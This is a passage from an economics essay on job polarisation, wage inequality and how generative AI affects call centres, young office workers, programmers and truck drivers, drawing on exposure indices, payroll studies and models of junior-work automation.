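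Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Goos and colleagues show that low-paid jobs grew relative to middle-paid ones, which can happen even if both lose share to high-paid jobs. It also matters whether jobs are ranked by pay or by education. A skilled manual job may pay more than an office job that requires more education, so it can be in the middle by pay and near the bottom by education. For the argument about well-paid semi-skilled work, pay is the more useful measure because it is what the employer saves by automating.

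### Middle-paid occupations and middle-paid people

The share of people earning middle wages has changed much less than the share in middle-paid occupations. Hunt and Nunn divided American workers into four equal groups by hourly pay in 1979, then adjusted the boundaries between the groups only for inflation in later years. The table combines the two middle groups.

| Hourly pay in 2018 dollars | Share of workers in 1979 | Share in 2018 |
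|---|---|---|
| $11.71 or less | 25% | 18% |
| $11.72 to $25.25 | 50% | 47% |
| More than $25.25 | 25% | 35% |

On this measure, the share of middle-paid jobs fell by only three percentage points, and more people moved up than down. Women moved up steadily for most of the period, while men moved down in the 1980s and only partly recovered.

Much of the improvement came from workers becoming older and better educated. Hunt and Nunn estimate that if age and education had stayed at their 1979 levels, the share of people in the lowest group would have risen considerably and the shares in the upper two groups would have fallen. This would have been a general move down the scale, not polarisation.

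The two methods give different results because pay varies widely within an occupation. Only half of the workers in the lowest-ranked occupations were among the lowest-paid tenth of all workers. Hunt and Nunn also calculate that 86% of the rise in American wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within occupations, so job shifts between occupations can directly explain little of it.

In Britain, Goos and Manning found a larger role for occupations. They estimated that, from 1976 to 1995, the changing mix of jobs accounted for about a third of the growth in the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile, and about half of that between the 90th percentile and the median. Both studies could be right, since they cover different countries and periods. This dispute does not affect Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation explains 52% of the rise in American inequality between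 groups, because they compared groups of people rather than occupations.

Wages in low-paid jobs are also hard to reconcile with the theory. In Britain, these jobs grew as a share of employment while their pay fell relative to middle-paid jobs. If employers had simply wanted more low-paid workers, that relative pay should have risen. Goos and Manning found that the growing number of women in work could explain only a small part of this, and suggested that weaker unions and minimum wages might explain more.

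In the United States, the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile widened in the 1980s and then stabilised, although middle-paid occupations kept losing share. Mishel and coauthors argued that a steady trend in jobs cannot explain a trend in wages that changed direction. But the theory does not firmly predict what happens to pay at the bottom, because well-paid people buying more meals out and child care may offset the pressure from displaced workers competing for low-paid jobs. The wage data are therefore weak evidence against employment polarisation, though they show that it can occur without wage polarisation.

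### What has changed since 2010?

American employment is no longer polarising, according to Deming and colleagues. Low-paid and high-paid occupations both gained share between 2000 and 2010, and gained much less between 2010 and 2016. From 2016 to 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about two percentage points, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than four.

Middle-paid work has continued to decline. Office and administrative jobs lost 22% of their employment share between 2012 and 2022, after losing 12% in the previous decade. Low-paid work, however, stopped growing. Jobs in catering, cleaning and personal care stalled in the early 2010s, several years before the pandemic, and health support was the only large category of service work that had clearly grown compared with twenty years earlier. The pandemic then eliminated many restaurant and personal care jobs,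 which had only partly recovered by 2024, so some of the change since 2016 may be temporary.

Retail sales jobs have also declined. The share of American workers in these jobs fell from 7.5% in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs, while total employment grew by more than 19 million. Deming and colleagues think better technology in online retail is the likely cause. Some of the work moved to warehousing and delivery, where employment grew.

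For other service jobs, they consider rising wages a more direct cause than technology. They cite David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew (2023), who found that competition for workers after the pandemic raised pay fastest for the lowest-paid workers and narrowed American wage gaps. If employers had stopped hiring cleaners and waiters because they no longer needed them, pay in those jobs would probably have fallen.

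Katz calls the narrowing of wage inequality over the past decade modest and notes that inequality is still high by historical standards. The pay advantage of college graduates has not grown since 2015, even though high-paid occupations have kept growing. Rising returns to education explained 75% of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33% between 2000 and 2023.

Higher pay in low-paid jobs could lead firms to automate more of that work, for example with self-service checkouts, as Acemoglu and Loebbing's model predicts. The fall in low-paid employment since 2016 is consistent with this, but the cause may instead be that employers could not find enough workers at the wages they offered.

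## Does generative AI target the same kind of work?

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, can do many tasks that nobody has managed to reduce to rules. Most measures suggest that it can do more of the work in well-paid office jobs than in semi-skilled manual ones. By late 2026, however, the clearest signs of job losses were in call centres and among office workers in their early twenties, most of whom earn much less than senior professionals.

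### How it differs from earlier machines

Conventional software follows steps that a programmer wrote. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns patterns from an enormous number of examples. It can write a tactful reply to an angry customer even though nobody can list the rules for being tactful. Tacit knowledge therefore protects fewer jobs from automation than it used to.

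Robots also differ from generative AI in cost. Every robot is expensive to install, but once a company has trained a language model, supplying it to another customer costs little. Customers usually pay by subscription or per use, which makes AI more practical than robots for small firms and for firms with fluctuating orders. But firms may still spend a lot on connecting the model to their records and reorganising work around it.

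Heavy use can also be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $550,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how fast these amounts have been growing. OpenAI probably pays less than list price for its own computing, but most other firms could not justify anything like this much use to replace an employee who earns $50,000 a year.

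### Which jobs AI could do, and where people use it

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, estimated how exposed occupations are to AI by having AI models score 19,000 work tasks. The scores covered how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs and how well evolution has adapted the brain to it. Management, science and engineering jobs scored as the most exposed and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as the least, with exposure rising with pay.

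These rankings agree fairly well with a widely used measure that Tyna Eloundou and coauthors published in 2024. Both relied on AI models for ratings and could share the same mistakes, so the agreement is weaker evidence that either is accurate. Eloundou's measure is also looser than the usual definition of exposure. It counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes, so a lawyer who could draft contracts twice as fast with AI is exposed even if no client would accept a contract without a lawyer.

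In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the tasks people were actually using AI for with those it could in theory do, giving more weight to uses that automated the work. Actual use covered only a fraction of what was feasible. Workers in the occupations with the highest use were more likely to be well paid, highly educated, older and female. Anthropic's customers may not be typical of all AI users, but the pattern by pay is similar to the pattern for exposure.

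However, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found only a small positive correlation between exposure and income, so many modestly paid office jobs can still be highly exposed. Higher wages were associated with uses of AI that help people do a task rather than do it for them. Among well-paid semi-skilled jobs, searching property records is probably much more exposed to language models than building tyres or driving an underground train.

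### Will AI reach down to low-paid work or up to professional work?

Acemoglu and Loebbing, whose model explains why machines often take over middle-paid work first, also simulated the effects of AI. They made machines better at the simplest and most complex tasks but left machines' greatest advantage over the median worker unchanged, to reflect the idea that AI will do little to improve tasks machines already do well, such as welding and payroll. They set the total gain in output equal to the gain from another 79% fall in the price of all capital, so that the two changes could be compared fairly.

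In this scenario, automation spreads further down the pay scale than it does when all machines become cheaper. Wages at the bottom do worse, and wages at the top rise more because the most skilled people keep their tasks and benefit from higher output. In an interview about the research, Loebbing said that the lower a worker's pay, the higher the risk of displacement could become. Acemoglu and Loebbing consider the scenario "more speculative" than their other simulations.

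The result depends on AI making machines much better at the simplest tasks. That is hard to reconcile with measures that rate construction and maintenance as the work least exposed to AI, since a language model cannot mop a floor or repair a roof. The result could still hold if AI soon makes robots much more capable, or if the low-paid work it takes over is mostly done at a desk or on the telephone.

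David Autor's 2024 argument, which Schaal summarises, is more hopeful. He suggests that AI might reverse wage polarisation by helping people without professional training make decisions that now require an expert. For example, a legal assistant with a good AI tool might prepare simple wills that now go to a solicitor. The assistant's work would become more valuable, while solicitors who specialise in simple wills would face more competition. The same mechanism appears in Autor and Thompson's later theory, in which pay falls when technology lowers the expertise a job requires.

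Experiments partly support this idea. In a study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, people who used ChatGPT for writing tasks from their own professions finished much faster and produced better work. Schaal concludes from such studies that weaker performers usually gain more when everyone does the same task. But when researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger ones did better and the weaker ones did worse, perhaps because the weaker ones asked for help with harder problems.

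Even if AI makes novices almost as good as experts, novices' pay may not rise. Employers might need fewer of them, or so many people might be able to do the job that employers have no reason to pay more. A model that helps a novice with a task one year may be able to do it alone the next.

Others expect AI to replace professionals directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* compares such forecasts with one from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists despite having more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging.

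Radiologists' high pay gave employers a strong reason to replace them with AI, but AI can do only part of their work. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and take responsibility for the report. An ageing population also needs more scans, which adds to demand for radiologists. Workers would have less protection in a job where the automated task takes up most of the day.

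### Call centres

Call-centre work is closer to semi-skilled work than radiology is, and much of it is looking up information and following a script. In October 2026, Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had been lower than a year earlier for eight quarters in a row, after rising in every previous year-on-year comparison since 2009.

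In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow at about the same rate as other office work. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, and a general slowdown in office hiring cannot explain the difference. Call-centre companies also expect to save money. TP aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year from AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%.

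Outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other office services, so some of the growth may be outside call centres. AI may also help overseas call centres win business. An economist quoted in Fortune (2026) suggested that AI makes it easier for firms to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. If so, AI could cut the total number of call-centre jobs and still move some of the remaining ones to the Philippines.

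The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, as one would expect if employers replaced their most expensive workers first. But call centres in poorer countries soon declined too, despite their low wages. This differs from the usual pattern with robots, probably because answering one more enquiry with software costs so little.

Most people who leave these jobs do not move up. Revelio Labs found that, in middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, software and similar fields, where their pay typically rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. These pay cuts suggest that some call-centre workers had been earning a rent, although their pay may also have fallen because their new employers did not need some of their skills.

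### Programmers and other young workers

Software developers are much better paid than call-centre workers, and AI has made rapid progress on their work. In a January 2026 talk, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20% since late 2022. Other changes may have contributed to the fall. Technology firms had hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic, and American tax rules for 2022 to 2024 stopped firms from deducting the full cost of developing software straight away.

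The same researchers looked beyond software in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in 2025. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records up to June 2026 for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. In July 2025 that gap was 15%.

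Experienced workers did not suffer a similar fall, and in the most exposed occupations employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Employment of young people fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell most where people used AI mainly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rose where they used it mainly for help. Basic pay hardly changed, as one would expect if wages are slow to adjust, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

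Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the decline, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Difference between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
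|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not statistically significant) |

Education is the hardest of these to interpret. If graduates' jobs declined for a reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of that effect. The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records, which include more large firms and more workers in exposed occupations.

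The main rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) uses data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Occupations that suit remote work are mostly the ones exposed to AI. Either factor alone predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared.

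Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring, because new employees learn more slowly and need more supervision when their colleagues are at home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with their own records and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and classified people as junior by position and work history instead of age.

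Remote work alone cannot easily explain why young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern among jobs that people can't easily do from home. The highly exposed jobs in this group include those of bank tellers, filing clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists.

Several of these are semi-skilled jobs, so they matter more than programming does to the argument about automation. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs appeared among workers up to age 30, not just those under 26. Experience may therefore protect people less in these jobs than in the professions. That would make sense if clerks learn most of the job in a few months and gain little knowledge after that that AI lacks.

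Some companies attribute layoffs to AI, but their statements are weak evidence of its effect, because an executive may find it easier to blame AI than to admit that the company hired too many people or that sales are falling. In the payroll data, young people in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. Anthropic also found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers. The main contrary evidence is a 2026 study, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

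### What happens when junior work disappears

Junior employees produce useful work, and doing it trains them for senior roles. If firms automate this work, they may later run short of experienced people, and there are several recent models of how this could happen.

In Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, people work for two periods. They can take a job that never requires experience, or enter a career in which they must do junior work first and senior work later. Output in that career is

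output = S^α × (J + k)^(1−α)

where S is senior labour, J is junior labour, k is the work of machines that can replace juniors, and α is the weight of senior work. Because machines and juniors are perfect substitutes, junior pay cannot exceed the cost of the machine. Cheaper junior work also makes seniors more productive, which raises their pay.

Suppose α is 0.6, and a person earns $40,000 a year in the first half of their career and $60,000 in the second. Someone starting out values a dollar of senior pay, twenty years away, at 50 cents. The table shows what happens when a machine can do the junior work more cheaply, assuming interest rates stay the same.

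| Junior pay | Senior pay | Value at the start of the career (junior pay plus half of senior pay) |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (no automation) | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| $38,000 | $62,100 | $69,000 |
| $10,000 | $151,200 | $85,600 |

A worker might instead have the option of a job that pays a fixed $46,500 a year, worth $69,750 on the same basis. Without automation, this worker chooses the career with a ladder. When junior pay falls to $38,000, the fixed-pay job looks better, even though it pays less over a lifetime. In the model, pay equals what a worker adds to output, so this worker now adds $46,500 a year instead of an average of about $50,000.

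If a machine is only slightly cheaper than a junior, it saves less than the economy loses when people choose other careers, so long-run output falls. In this example, a machine that costs $10,000 raises long-run output because senior pay rises enough to attract more people to the career.

The fall in output is not a market failure, because any policy that prevented it would make someone worse off. People who are already senior when the machine is introduced gain, since they earned full junior pay and now receive higher senior pay. The market does fail in related models by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, by Enrique Ide, and by Hassan Afrouzi and coauthors, because private incentives don't reflect the full value of what juniors learn. For instance, a firm that trains a junior may lose the benefit when a competitor hires that person.

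Asriyan and colleagues tested their model with data on robots, not AI. Industries in which robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces became older, and the pay gap between younger and older workers widened. The researchers' simulation suggests that robots raised total output, including what people produce outside paid work, but that measured GDP hardly grew because so many people left the labour force.

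AI could also help juniors learn and so reach senior work sooner, a possibility emphasised in other research that Lambert and Schindler cite. But juniors can't learn this way at a firm that has stopped hiring them. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, quoted in Fortune (2026), expects many firms to find training by experience too expensive in the short run.

These models apply less directly to semi-skilled jobs, which people learn in weeks or months. But such jobs can lead to better ones. Revelio Labs notes that call centres have been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries.

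### Driverless trucks and taxis

Driving is a good test of whether AI can take over semi-skilled manual work, because in 2003 economists used city driving as an example of a task that nobody could write down as rules. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some American cities, and driverless trucks have begun limited commercial work. Ordinary roads are harder than the mines where driverless haul trucks already work, since the operator cannot control who else uses them. Bratanova, Mason and colleagues (2025), in *Truck drivers and automation*, examined the work of Australia's 204,000 truck drivers and concluded that machines would take over the driving but people would still do many other tasks, such as inspecting vehicles and managing cargo. Drivers who had to change jobs could probably match their pay by driving buses or operating earthmoving equipment, while delivery and forklift jobs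 were plentiful but paid less. Truck driving is also dangerous, and Australian employers struggle to fill vacancies, so they have reasons to automate even if drivers earn no rent. In one 2024 trial, professional drivers kept control throughout while the automated system ran in the background, an arrangement that saves no labour.

### Is pay, rent or ease of checking the best guide?

AI makes mistakes that can be hard to spot, so the cost of using it includes paying someone to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person one hour. AI can do it for $5 but gets it wrong a quarter of the time, and someone on the same pay then has to redo it. The table shows the average cost per task.

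| Worker's cost per hour | Person does the task | AI, with a 5-minute check | AI, with a 50-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $12 | $27 |
| $60 | $60 | $25 | $70 |

The firm saves money at both wages if checks are quick, and more on the better-paid worker, but it loses money at both if checks are slow. Higher pay makes AI more attractive but also makes checking more expensive, because the person who checks is paid more too. With an assembly robot, by contrast, a firm can often measure the finished part automatically.

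Evidence from OpenAI shows that AI's results can vary widely even across tasks done by highly paid people. By October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run one. Pay cannot explain this difference. Ease of checking may not fully explain it either, since engineers can test code by running it. The agents may be worse at writing complex code, and a high failure rate makes AI expensive even when the mistakes are easy to find.

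Pay predicts exposure, but it is a poor guide to the job losses so far. If firms were mainly trying to remove their most expensive employees, senior staff in exposed occupations would have fared worse than junior staff, but they have not. Call-centre workers in middle-income countries are among the lowest-paid office workers, yet their employment has stalled or fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that once gave firms a reason to hire beginners, which fits both junior staff and call-centre workers reasonably well.

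An important weakness of this evidence is that some of the difference between age groups may reflect how firms cut jobs, not which tasks AI does best. A firm can stop hiring beginners without paying redundancy money or breaking a contract, while removing senior staff is slower and more expensive. If this explains part of the difference, older workers could lose jobs later, when firms have had time to reorganise.

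Worker rents are the least tested of the three. Acemoglu and Restrepo could estimate rents in automated jobs because they had several decades of wage data, whereas the studies of generative AI cover only a few years and mostly measure employment. Young employees have had little time to gain seniority or bargaining power, so they probably earn smaller rents than their older colleagues. This is only weak evidence against the idea that firms have used AI mainly to avoid paying high rents, because senior employees also know things that AI does not.

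Ease of checking and how often AI gets the task right are therefore the best guide for now to which work generative AI targets. No study appears to have directly compared them with pay and rents as predictors. A proper test would compare jobs with similar tasks and equally quick checks but different pay, such as unionised and non-union call centres that answer the same kinds of enquiries.
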